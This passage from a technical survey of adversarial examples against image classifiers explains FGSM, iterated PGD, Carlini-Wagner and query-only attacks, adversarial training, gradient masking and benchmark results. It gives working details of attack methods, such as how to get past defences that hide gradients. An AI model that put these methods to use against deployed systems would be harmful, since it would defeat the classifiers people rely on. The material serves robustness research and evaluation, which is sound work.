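With only two classes, this is the same step as before, because raising the probability of one class lowers that of the other. With more classes, the two steps can differ. In the earlier cat picture example, suppose brightening one pixel raises the dog logit and leaves the cat and fox logits unchanged. An untargeted attacker brightens the pixel, which takes probability away from "cat". An attacker who wants "fox" darkens it, because brightening it would also take probability away from "fox".

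Kurakin and colleagues choose the target class at random or use the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The second choice avoids trivial errors, such as mistaking one breed of dog for another, but it is the hardest target to reach in a single step. The network often puts the picture in a third class instead, which they still count as an error.

### Exact for logistic regression

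Logistic regression is a linear model for two classes, which Goodfellow and colleagues label y = 1 and y = −1. The probability of class 1 is σ(w · x + b), where b is a constant. The loss is

ζ(−y(w · x + b)), where ζ(z) = ln(1 + exp(z))

The function ζ, called softplus, always rises with z. To maximise the loss, the attacker therefore only has to make y(w · x + b) as small as possible, and this is the linear problem already solved. The best change is η = −yε · sign(w), which lowers y(w · x + b) by ε‖w‖₁. The worst loss within the budget is

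ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x + b))

FGSM finds this maximum exactly. The gradient of the loss points along −yw for every picture of class y, so the attacker needs to compute it only once. Clipping may leave the loss below the value given by the formula, but the result is still the best possible within the valid range, because each pixel value moves as far in its best direction as that range allows.

Goodfellow and colleagues print the worst-case loss as ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w · x − b)), but it should be ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x + b)). The two formulas agree for y = 1, but for y = −1 the printed one makes the attack lower the loss. For example, suppose a picture of class −1 has a score w · x + b of −2.94, and ε‖w‖₁ is 5.9. The attack raises the loss from 0.05 to 3.0, but the printed formula gives 0.0001. Their statement that the sign of the gradient is −sign(w) also holds only for y = 1.

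Without clipping, no change within the budget ε can flip a picture's label when y(w · x + b) is greater than ε‖w‖₁. The picture's L∞ distance to the boundary is |w · x + b| / ‖w‖₁. In the example with 150,528 pixel values, this distance is 2.94 divided by 1,505, or about half a grey level.

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the training loss. The weight-decay penalty is the same however confident the model is. In the worst-case loss, the term is inside the softplus, so it has almost no effect once the correct class is far enough ahead. With ε‖w‖₁ at 5.9 and y(w · x + b) at 15, the loss is only 0.0001. Goodfellow and colleagues tried both approaches on a deeper network. Training on FGSM examples worked with ε = 0.25, but a weight-decay coefficient of just 0.0025 on the first layer was too large and left the network with over 5% error on its training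 images.

### The first results

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on several kinds of model. A shallow softmax classifier computes its logits from the pixels without hidden layers. A maxout network has hidden units that each output the largest of several weighted sums. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The last column gives the average confidence in the wrong labels.

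| Model | Images | ε | Error rate under attack | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also applies the method to a logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s. The attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. The pattern added to the images was given by the signs of the model's weights, and people could not readily see that it had anything to do with 3s or 7s.

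For a system that checks confidence, the last column matters as much as the error rates. The wrong predictions of the MNIST maxout network had an average confidence of 97.6%, so at least 88% of them would have passed a confidence threshold of 80%.

Averaging several models gave little protection against the attack. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of examples made against the whole ensemble and 87.9% of examples made against just one member. The attack also worked on a generative model, which learns what digits look like as well as how to label them. Its error rate was 0.88% on ordinary digits and 97.5% on adversarial ones.

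These results are for networks from 2014, mostly on small images, and some of the perturbation budgets were large. They showed that an attack that takes very little compute could defeat models that classified ordinary test images well. They did not measure how well the models would withstand the best attack within the same budget, because FGSM finds that attack only when the model's scores are linear in the input.

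### How preprocessing changes ε

How large a change ε allows depends on the scale of the pixel values. On MNIST, where the values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.25 lets each pixel change by about 64 grey levels in either direction, which would ruin many photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this size for MNIST by noting that the digits are almost purely black and white, with each pixel recording "ink" or "no ink", and that people can easily read the altered digits.

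For CIFAR-10, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" uses ε = 0.1 on data preprocessed to have a standard deviation of about 0.5. This ε is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is not necessarily 10% of the range from black to white. In the paper's best-known example, an attack with ε = 0.007 makes GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, label a panda as a gibbon. The paper describes 0.007 as the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, that step would be 0.0039, so the figure fits a scale about twice as wide, such as −1 to 1.

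Many networks subtract an average μ from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation s, so a change of ε in the original picture becomes a change of ε/s in the network's input. With s = 0.25, a budget of 8/255 becomes 0.125, and the clipping limits become −μ/s and (1 − μ)/s. An attacker who applies 8/255 directly to the rescaled input uses only a quarter of the intended budget, which makes the network look more robust than it is. Rescaling does not change the direction of an FGSM step, because dividing by a positive number preserves every sign, but it can change the direction of an L2 step if s differs between colours. Whitening mixes the values of different pixels, so no single factor converts one budget into the other.

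Papernot and colleagues leave preprocessing to users of their library and ask them to report it, along with the software version and the settings of each attack.

### Where one step fails

FGSM always changes the input by the full budget, in the direction that raises the loss fastest at the starting point. If the loss curves, this can overshoot. Suppose the loss at a distance t along the FGSM direction is 1 + 4t − 10t². It starts at 1, peaks at 1.4 when t = 0.2, and is back at 1 when t = 0.4. With a budget of 0.4, FGSM therefore leaves the loss unchanged, although a change half as large would have raised it.

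A single-step attack can get weaker as its budget grows. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet network, with a single step towards the least likely class. Accuracy fell from 78.4% on ordinary images to 30.8% at a budget of two grey levels and 27.2% at eight, then rose to 29.5% at sixteen. With 50,000 test images, this rise of 2.3 points is far too large to be chance. The best possible attack cannot get weaker as the budget grows, since it can always use less than the full budget. Untargeted FGSM did not show this reversal on a similar network, but it gained little from a larger budget, with accuracy at 40.7% for two levels and 36.7% for sixteen.

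Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, compared single-step attacks with multi-step ones. For Inception v3 with standard training, a single step towards the least likely class reached on average only 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found. They write that it got "within 19% of the optimum loss", but they treat a fall to 7% for another network as a worse approximation, so the number must be the share reached. The single-step and multi-step changes also pointed in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.13 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

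A random start makes the single step stronger. Tramèr and colleagues first move every pixel value up or down at random by α, then compute the gradient at the new point and take a sign step of ε − α. With ε = 16/256 and α half of that, the random start raised the error rate of Inception v3 from 69.6% to 80.0%. Two gradient steps raised it to 86.3%. With these settings, the random move and the gradient step cancel out for about half the pixel values, so the random-start attack is stronger than the plain single step even though it leaves those values unchanged.

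Tramèr and colleagues take the result as evidence that the loss is less smooth right next to the original images, which makes the gradient there misleading. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation for why random starts help in training on FGSM examples. A random start reduces the expected size of the total change, and the linear approximation is more accurate for smaller changes. Both effects could contribute to the improvement.

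Gradients can also fail because the network is too confident. Suppose the only classes are cat and dog, and the cat logit leads by 20. The probability of "dog" is then about 2 × 10⁻⁹. FGSM can still use a gradient this small, since it needs only the signs. But a computer that works with about seven significant digits rounds the probability of "cat" to exactly 1. The loss's derivative with respect to the cat logit becomes 0, so the gradient no longer includes any pixel's effect on that logit. With a lead of 110, the probability of "dog" also rounds to 0 and the whole gradient vanishes. FGSM then returns the original picture, and a naive test would count the network as robust.

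FGSM can miss many adversarial examples that a better attack finds. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reports on a network, trained on FGSM examples, that classified 78.0% of ordinary test images correctly and 73.0% under FGSM with a budget of 8/255. Under an attack with many small steps and the same budget, its accuracy was 0.0%. An attack that estimates gradients from random trial changes, instead of using the network's own gradients, reduced it to 2.0%. FGSM missed these adversarial examples because the gradient at the original image gave a poor direction for raising the loss over a longer distance.

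### A theorem for random networks

One step is provably enough for a large class of untrained networks. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study the function

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ_ℓ a_ℓ ψ(w_ℓ · x)

where x has d values and length √d, and k is the number of hidden units. Each unit has a weight vector w_ℓ of d random Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d and an output weight a_ℓ that is 1 or −1 with equal chance. The function ψ is the unit's nonlinearity, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted class.

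For smooth ψ, the theorem gives the following guarantee. Choose any small failure probability γ. If d and k are large enough, then with probability at least 1 − γ,

sign f(x + η∇f(x)) ≠ sign f(x)

for a number η whose size is a constant times √log(1/γ) and whose sign is opposite to that of f(x). The length of the step is also at most a constant times √log(1/γ). It does not grow with d, while the length of x does. For an input with 150,528 values, x has length 388, so a step of length 3 would be less than 1% of it.

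The proof uses three facts, each of which holds with high probability. The output f(x) has magnitude around 1 or less. The gradient has a length that neither vanishes nor grows as d increases. And the gradient hardly changes within any distance much smaller than √d, because the curvature of f shrinks roughly as 1/√d. Suppose f(x) = 1, and the attacker takes a step that would lower it by 2 if f were exactly linear. If the gradient changes by at most 10% of its length along the way, the new output is within 0.2 of −1, so the sign has flipped.

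ReLU networks need a separate proof because the slope of a ReLU jumps at zero. Bubeck and colleagues show that a short step switches only a small share of the units on or off, so the gradient still changes little. This proof requires k to be somewhat larger than d, and both proofs require k to grow more slowly than an exponential function of d. An earlier result by Daniely and Schacham covered ReLU networks with far fewer units than inputs, but needed many gradient steps. These results left open a narrow range of widths around k = d and networks of exponential width.

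The step in the theorem follows the gradient itself, as in the L2 version of the attack. The argument should also apply to FGSM, because the bound on the change in the gradient holds for every direction. In these networks the gradient is spread over many coordinates, so a sign step of about 1/√d per coordinate would have a similar effect on f.

Bubeck and colleagues regard their theorems as theoretical confirmation of the linear explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed. The support is limited because the theorems concern networks with random weights. Training changes the weights and can make the loss curve sharply near the data, as in the network with 73.0% accuracy under FGSM.

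Later work extended the theory. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves for a broader class of nonlinearities that the output's sign flips with high probability while the size of the step relative to x tends to zero. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) covers deeper networks, which Bubeck and colleagues had tested only by experiment, with up to six hidden layers of random weights. In those experiments, a single step flipped the sign for all 10,000 samples when the network had one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 units. Deeper networks also reached 100%, but they needed more inputs and units.

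## Iterated attacks and adversarial training

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original picture, and follows it to the edge of the budget. An iterated attack takes shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, changing direction if necessary. Biggio and colleagues had already attacked PDF detectors this way in 2013. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio made FGSM iterative in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016) and called the attack the basic iterative method. Madry and colleagues added a random start in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Their version, projected gradient descent (PGD), became the usual test of image classifiers.

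### Small steps inside the budget

Under an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker does the following:

1. Start from the original picture x (basic iterative method), or first add a random change of up to ε to every pixel value (PGD).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture x_t, and move every value by a step size α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result. If a value has moved more than ε from its original, return it to the nearest permitted value, and clip it to the valid range.
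4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

As a formula, this is

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇J(θ, x_t, y)))

where Π stands for the projection. Yan and Yin give this formula for both attacks, but then describe the projection as PGD's improvement on the older method. The basic iterative method also projects, so the real difference is the random start.

Suppose the loss depends on two pixel values and equals 2 + 0.06a + 0.02b − 0.01ab, where a and b are the changes to them in grey levels. The budget is 8 levels. At the original picture both derivatives are positive, so FGSM raises both values by 8. The last term then cancels the gain from the other two, and the loss stays at 2. The table shows two steps of the basic iterative method with a step size of 5.

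| | a | b | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.06, 0.02 |
| After the first step | 5 | 5 | 2.15 | 0.01, −0.03 |
| After the second step | 10 | 0 | 2.60 | |
| After projection | 8 | 0 | 2.48 | 0.06, −0.06 |

After the first step, the derivative for the second value is negative, so the attacker lowers that value again. Two more steps reach a = 8 and b = −8, where the loss is 2.96, the highest the budget allows.

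The result also depends on the starting point. From a random start at a = 3 and b = −4, one step reaches a loss of 2.96. From a = −6 and b = 7, the attack moves to a = −8 and b = 8 and stays there with a loss of 2.32, because every small permitted change from that point lowers the loss. Attackers therefore often run PGD from several random starts and keep the most damaging result for each picture.

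### The Carlini-Wagner loss

PGD looks for the highest loss within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the problem of finding the smallest change that produces a chosen label t. Yan and Yin give their objective as

minimise ‖δ‖_p + c · g(x + δ), where g(x + δ) = max(max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ)

Here z_i is the logit of class i for the altered picture. The function g measures how far the highest logit among the other classes exceeds the logit of t, and it is negative when t has the highest logit. It stops decreasing once the logit of t exceeds all the others by κ.

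This loss still works when the network is so confident that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. If the attacker wants a cat picture labelled "dog", the derivative of g is 1 for the cat logit and −1 for the dog logit, however far the cat logit is ahead. Carlini and Wagner used this to defeat defensive distillation, a training method that produced such large logits that the usual gradients vanished and attacks failed.

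The loss also makes it easier to find a small change. Cross-entropy keeps falling after the label has changed, so Szegedy and colleagues needed exactly the right penalty to stop at the boundary. In the earlier example, the wanted logit trailed by 2 and gained 4 for each unit of distance. With κ = 0, the Carlini-Wagner objective has its minimum at a distance of 0.5, on the boundary, for every c above 0.25. With κ = 2, the minimum moves to a distance of 1, where the wanted logit leads by 2. A larger κ gives a more confident mistake, which is more likely to transfer to another model.

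### Attacks that need only outputs

An attacker who cannot compute the target's gradient can run PGD on a substitute model, but more steps do not always help. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that multi-step examples transferred somewhat less well than single-step ones, and recommended single-step methods for black-box attacks. A likely reason is that repeated steps fit details of the substitute's loss that the target does not share.

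One remedy is to average over steps. The momentum iterative method, which Yan and Yin include in their survey, keeps a running total of gradients:

m_{t+1} = μ · m_t + ∇J(x_t) / ‖∇J(x_t)‖₁

The attacker moves along m instead of the latest gradient. Directions that recur across steps build up in m, while those that appear only once fade.

Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, needs neither a substitute model nor a gradient. The attacker picks a random square in the picture and changes all of its pixels by the full budget, choosing at random whether to raise or lower each colour. The attacker keeps the change if it reduces the true class's lead in the target's scores, and otherwise discards it. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

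The attacker can measure the lead from probabilities alone, since ln(p_cat / p_dog) equals the difference between the two logits. In the three-class example, ln(0.705 / 0.259) is 1. If adding a square reduces the lead to 0.8, the attacker keeps the square. If the next one raises the lead to 0.9, the attacker removes it and tries another. Such a search usually needs far more runs of the model than PGD does, but hiding gradients cannot stop it.

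### Training as a contest

Adversarial training uses these attacks to improve the model. In the notation of the earlier sections, the aim is

min_θ E_{(x,y)} [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over training pictures. For each batch, an attack looks for the change δ that raises the loss most. The training step then adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss on the altered pictures, and the process repeats with a new attack on the updated model.

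The training step treats the perturbation δ as fixed, although the best attack depends on the model parameters θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this if δ is the unique best attack, because the shift in the best δ caused by a small change in θ has no first-order effect on the loss. The justification fails for a weak attack, because training then lowers the loss at a point that is not the worst one.

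Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for the inner problem and gave ordinary and adversarial pictures equal weight:

½ J(θ, x, y) + ½ J(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ), y)

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also improved accuracy on ordinary digits, where a larger network's error averaged 0.78% over five training runs, compared with 1.14% without adversarial training.

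Training on random noise was not an effective substitute for training on adversarial examples. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with every pixel value randomly moved up or down by ε, its error rate under FGSM was still 86.2%. With noise drawn uniformly from between −ε and ε, it was 90.4%. Random changes mostly cancel out along the direction an attack would use, so the training data rarely included a difficult example.

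The adversarially trained network misclassified its remaining errors with an average confidence of 81.4%, compared with 97.6% for the original network. A filter that rejects predictions below 80% confidence would still accept many of the remaining errors.

The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the adversarial examples made for the original network, slightly more than the 17.9% it misclassified when attacked by FGSM with full access. An attacker with full access could also use the transferred examples, so FGSM must have missed some inputs that the network misclassifies. The original network misclassified 40.9% of the examples made for the adversarially trained one.

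### Why one-step training can collapse

Training reinforces any change that lowers the loss, even one that helps only against the attack used in training. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this when they perturbed hidden layers instead of pixels. Networks whose hidden values had no upper limit learned to make those values so large that the perturbation had little effect.

Kurakin and colleagues found another shortcut on ImageNet, which they called label leaking. Some adversarially trained networks classified adversarial pictures more accurately than unmodified ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, so the pattern it adds can reveal the label. In logistic regression, for example, the attack subtracts ε · sign(w) from every picture of class 1 and adds it to every picture of class −1. A network that recognised this pattern could identify the class without using the object in the picture.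 Using the network's predicted label in the attack instead of the true one avoids the leak.

A more serious failure is catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to almost zero during one-step training while accuracy under FGSM stays high. An example is the network from the previous section with 73.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under a multi-step attack. Training can cause this by making the loss curve along the FGSM step. In the earlier example of a curved loss, the full step ended where the loss was back at its starting value. One-step training minimizes the loss only at that endpoint, so it can leave the peak halfway along in place.

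*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares one-step and multi-step training on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. N-FGSM adds extra noise before its single step, which usually helps prevent the collapse. N-AAER adds a further penalty to the training loss for the same purpose. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

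| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 22.68% | 14.57% | 10.30% | 0.00% |
| N-AAER | 22.93% | 14.73% | 10.35% | 3.46% |
| Ten-step PGD | 23.78% | 15.61% | 10.93% | 4.13% |

N-FGSM is within about a point of PGD training for perturbations up to 16/255, but it collapses at 32/255. A perturbation that large can change what a small image shows, so the last column is better read as a stress test of the training method than as a realistic threat.

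### Training on PGD examples

Madry and colleagues used PGD for the inner maximum. Because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, a network can't achieve a low training loss just by making the loss dip at the end of one long step. But ten attack steps and one parameter update need eleven gradient computations per batch, while ordinary training needs one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite an estimate that training a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long as training an ordinary one.

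They reduced the computation needed by training first on small pictures with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size pictures with a three-step attack. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, using one, two or three attack steps in the first stage gave robust accuracies of 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5% under 20-step PGD. The number of steps mattered more in the second stage, where one step gave 50.6% and three gave 52.5%. One-step training did not collapse in these tests, even when both stages used it.

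Results on CIFAR-10 also suggest that one-step training can work at moderate perturbation sizes. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, lists the PGD-trained network of Madry and colleagues at 44.04% robust accuracy at 8/255. A smaller network from *Fast is better than free*, which revived training with FGSM and a random start, reaches 43.21%.

### How defences hide gradients

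Some defences mask gradients by design, for example by rounding the pixels, while others come to mask them during training. In both cases, the adversarial examples remain. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined nine defences from the 2018 ICLR machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Athalye and colleagues found no masking in the other two, one of which was adversarial training with PGD.

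If a defence rounds each pixel value to one of eight levels before classification, the derivative of the rounding is zero almost everywhere, so PGD stays where it started. Athalye and colleagues kept the rounding in the forward pass but replaced it in the backward pass with the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The resulting gradient is approximate but usually points in a useful direction. They called the method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). To attack defences that transform the image at random, for instance by resizing it, they averaged the gradient over many random draws of the transformation.

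Some test results suggest masking. A multi-step attack should do at least as well as a single-step one, and an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it. An attack with an unlimited budget should defeat any classifier. If a defence breaks one of these rules, the attack is probably too weak. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness tests, compares white-box and black-box attacks as one of its checks and raises an alarm when the results differ by more than 0.15.

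### AutoAttack as a common test

Adaptive attacks take time and skill, and two research groups may attack the same defence with different success. Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to make results comparable. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, which adjusts its own step size.
- Auto-PGD aimed at particular wrong labels, with a loss called the difference of logits ratio.
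- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary.
- Square Attack, which still works when gradients are masked.

A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The settings are fixed, so nobody can weaken the test by choosing too few steps or a poor step size.

The Carlini-Wagner margin and cross-entropy both change in size with the scale of the logits, and the difference of logits ratio removes this dependence. Its untargeted form takes the true class's logit minus the largest other logit, divides by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, and reverses the sign. For a cat picture with logits of 3 for cat and 2 and 0 for the other classes, the loss is −(3 − 2) / (3 − 0), or −1/3. Doubling all the logits leaves the loss at −1/3, so scaling up a network's logits does not weaken the attack.

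*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool. Many published defences have failed against it. Four networks on RobustBench, all proposed as defences, have clean accuracies between 89% and 94% but robust accuracies of 1.35% or less.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robust accuracy, because it is not designed for any particular defence. RobustBench tries to limit the problem by excluding networks that use randomness, solve an optimisation problem for every prediction or generally have zero gradients. It also records the result of any stronger attack. The table shows three networks made by adding a component to one that was already robust. The last column gives the original network's lowest recorded robust accuracy.

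| Added component | AutoAttack | Stronger attack | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading network of 2024 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, on a network from 2023 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE block, on a network from 2021 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, and a neural ODE block computes its output by solving a differential equation. Each addition appears to make the network more robust when tested with AutoAttack alone, but makes it less robust than the original under stronger attacks. The stronger attack was BPDA for MeanSparse and examples transferred from the original network for the neural ODE block.

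### Robust accuracy in 2026

The best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench in April 2026, a model from 2024, classified 93.68% of ordinary test pictures correctly and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues reported 83.9% on ordinary pictures and 71.0% under attack at 4/255 in 2024, though the second figure is their own measurement on 5,000 pictures, not a leaderboard result. The table shows how robust accuracy has changed.

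| Data and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| | Madry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| | Best entry in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| | Best entry from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| | Best entry in April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best before Wang and colleagues | 78.9% | 59.6% |
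| | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The leading CIFAR-10 network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), in which Bartoldson and colleagues studied how robustness depends on network size and training data. They trained it on 500 million samples, mostly synthetic pictures. They also found from the trends that earlier work had used computation inefficiently. A 2023 network had reached 70.69%, and a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59% with the same training budget. A network trained only on synthetic pictures reached 71.7%.

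Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% however much computation went into training. In a small study, they estimated that people would also reach about 90%, because some pictures altered within the budget no longer show their original class. The best network is about 16 points below the estimated limit, and they considered it impractical to close this gap by scaling alone.

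Two years later, the record is unbeaten on the leaderboard, where Bunzel (2026, *VanillaBench*) notes that the newest model dates from 2024. Bunzel lists the MeanSparse network as the most robust, at 75.28%, but this is the AutoAttack figure that BPDA reduced to 73.10%. The best ImageNet entry in the comparison, at 62.12%, also uses MeanSparse, so its figure may be too high for the same reason.

Robust networks lose some accuracy on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared them with normally trained networks of the same design and found an average loss of 7.9 percentage points for 41 CIFAR-10 networks and 8.5 for 30 ImageNet networks. The accuracies of the normally trained networks came from published papers and model collections, so differences in training recipes account for part of the gap.

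Wang and colleagues improved both measures by scaling up. They trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion pictures from the web, using about 12 times the computation of the previous record. The network was trained against only L∞ attacks, but its accuracy was still 70.4% under L2 attacks with a budget of 2. Its robustness carried over less well to attacks that limit the sum of the absolute changes, where accuracy was 46.7%.

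### Vision-language classifiers

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from pictures and their captions instead of fixed class labels. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification, since the model needs no labelled examples of the classes. An attacker can use the gradient of the match score in the same way as the gradient of a logit.

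In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a version of CLIP called ΔCLIP on adversarial pictures from the start. The attack changed each picture so that the model would match it to the wrong caption, and the number of attack steps grew from two to four as training moved to larger pictures. Two earlier methods, TeCoA and FARE, instead briefly trained a finished CLIP model on adversarial versions of ImageNet pictures. The table compares the models on ImageNet and on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers got them wrong. The attacks have a budget of 4/255.

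| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | ImageNet-A, clean | ImageNet-A, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 76.6% | 0% | 77.5% | 0% |
| TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 19.8% | 3.0% |
| FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 23.7% | 2.6% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 60.0% | 46.1% | 21.6% |

Training on web data alone did not make CLIP robust, since the attack reduced its accuracy to zero on both sets. ΔCLIP was much more accurate under attack and lost little clean accuracy on ImageNet. Wang, Xie and colleagues claim "little-to-no cost" on clean data in general, but on ImageNet-A, ΔCLIP is 31 points less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP before any attack. ΔCLIP is also a larger network than the others and was trained on a different image dataset, so the comparison does not show how much of its advantage is due to using adversarial training from the start.

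## Why adversarial examples exist and transfer

Researchers can make adversarial examples and train against them, but they still disagree about what causes them. A good explanation has to cover why small changes in the right direction do more damage than large random ones, and why those small changes often transfer to other networks.

### Linear models and broad regions of error

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity, because many tiny changes, each aligned with a weight, add up to a large change in the score. On this account, if the loss rises steadily along a direction, any large enough step that way should cause an error, and so should steps in other directions that have a positive dot product with the gradient. Adversarial examples would then fill broad regions rather than the rare pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested.

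To check this, Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed an image of a handwritten 4 by varying amounts along its FGSM direction. The logits of a maxout network changed almost linearly with the size of the perturbation, and the wrong labels stayed the same over wide ranges. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets, though the published plot shows only one digit.

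"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" proposes that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the linear classifier that one would learn from the same data. That classifier has much the same weights whichever sample of pictures it learns from, so an attack on one network should work on the others and produce the same wrong label. The paper tested adversarial examples that fooled a deep maxout network on two simpler models, a shallow softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only to inputs close to a stored centre.

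| Second model | Same wrong label, all examples | Same wrong label, when both models are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | 54.6% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 16.0% | 54.3% |

Dividing the first figure by the second gives error rates on these examples of about 65% for the softmax classifier and 29% for the RBF network. Two models choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would agree 11% of the time, so both figures in the last column are high. They do not show that linearity is the reason, because any two reasonable models might agree on "9" if an attack makes a 4 slightly more like a 9. Goodfellow and colleagues concede that their hypothesis does not explain all the shared mistakes. The hypothesis also fits poorly with the earlier finding that images made for a linear classifier fooled deeper networks less than 4% of the time, although those images had only just crossed the linear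 classifier's boundary.

Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021), in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, report an objection by Tanay and Griffin, who read the linear account as implying that every linear classifier has adversarial examples and that the problem gets worse with more dimensions. Tanay and Griffin found counterexamples to both claims. A simple one is a linear classifier that separates white pictures from black ones by their average brightness. To fool it, an attacker has to change every pixel by half the full range, however many pixels there are. The objection shows that linearity does not always cause adversarial examples, but Goodfellow and colleagues had argued only that it can.

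*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) poses a more direct challenge. A ReLU network is exactly linear until one of its units switches on or off, and the paper's tool, ExactLine, finds every switch along a straight line between two images. Sotoudeh and Thakur ran it on lines from test images to FGSM versions with a different label. The lines crossed many linear pieces, whereas a network that was linear over the whole step would have shown only one. For a normally trained MNIST network, the FGSM direction had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a random direction. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so for about a quarter of the images the FGSM direction had no more pieces than a random one.

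Many linear pieces could still have almost the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original picture with the gradients along the way to the adversarial example. They found an average error of more than 250% and concluded that the basic assumption of the linear account is false. Their result rules out the strict version of that account, in which a picture and its adversarial example lie on the same linear piece. It is weaker evidence against a looser version, in which the loss only has to keep rising along the step. If the gradient grew to 3.5 times its length without changing direction, the error would also be 250%, but FGSM would work better than expected.

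Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained for robustness had up to five times fewer linear pieces to cross. This can be consistent with the explanation that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, even though fewer pieces suggest a more linear function. The estimated increase in loss from FGSM, ε‖∇J‖₁, depends on the slope, and a linear function can be nearly flat. They leave open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust or merely results from robust training.

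### Errors that are close to almost every point

Another explanation starts from the space of inputs instead of the network. In many high-dimensional spaces, a set that contains a fair share of the probability lies close to almost every point. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines it through the function

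α(ε) = the largest value of 1 − μ(A_ε) over all sets A with μ(A) ≥ ½

Here μ(A) is the chance that a random input lies in A, and A_ε contains every point within ε of A. So α(ε) is the largest share of inputs that can lie further than ε from a set containing half of them. On high-dimensional spheres, α(ε) falls exponentially as ε grows.

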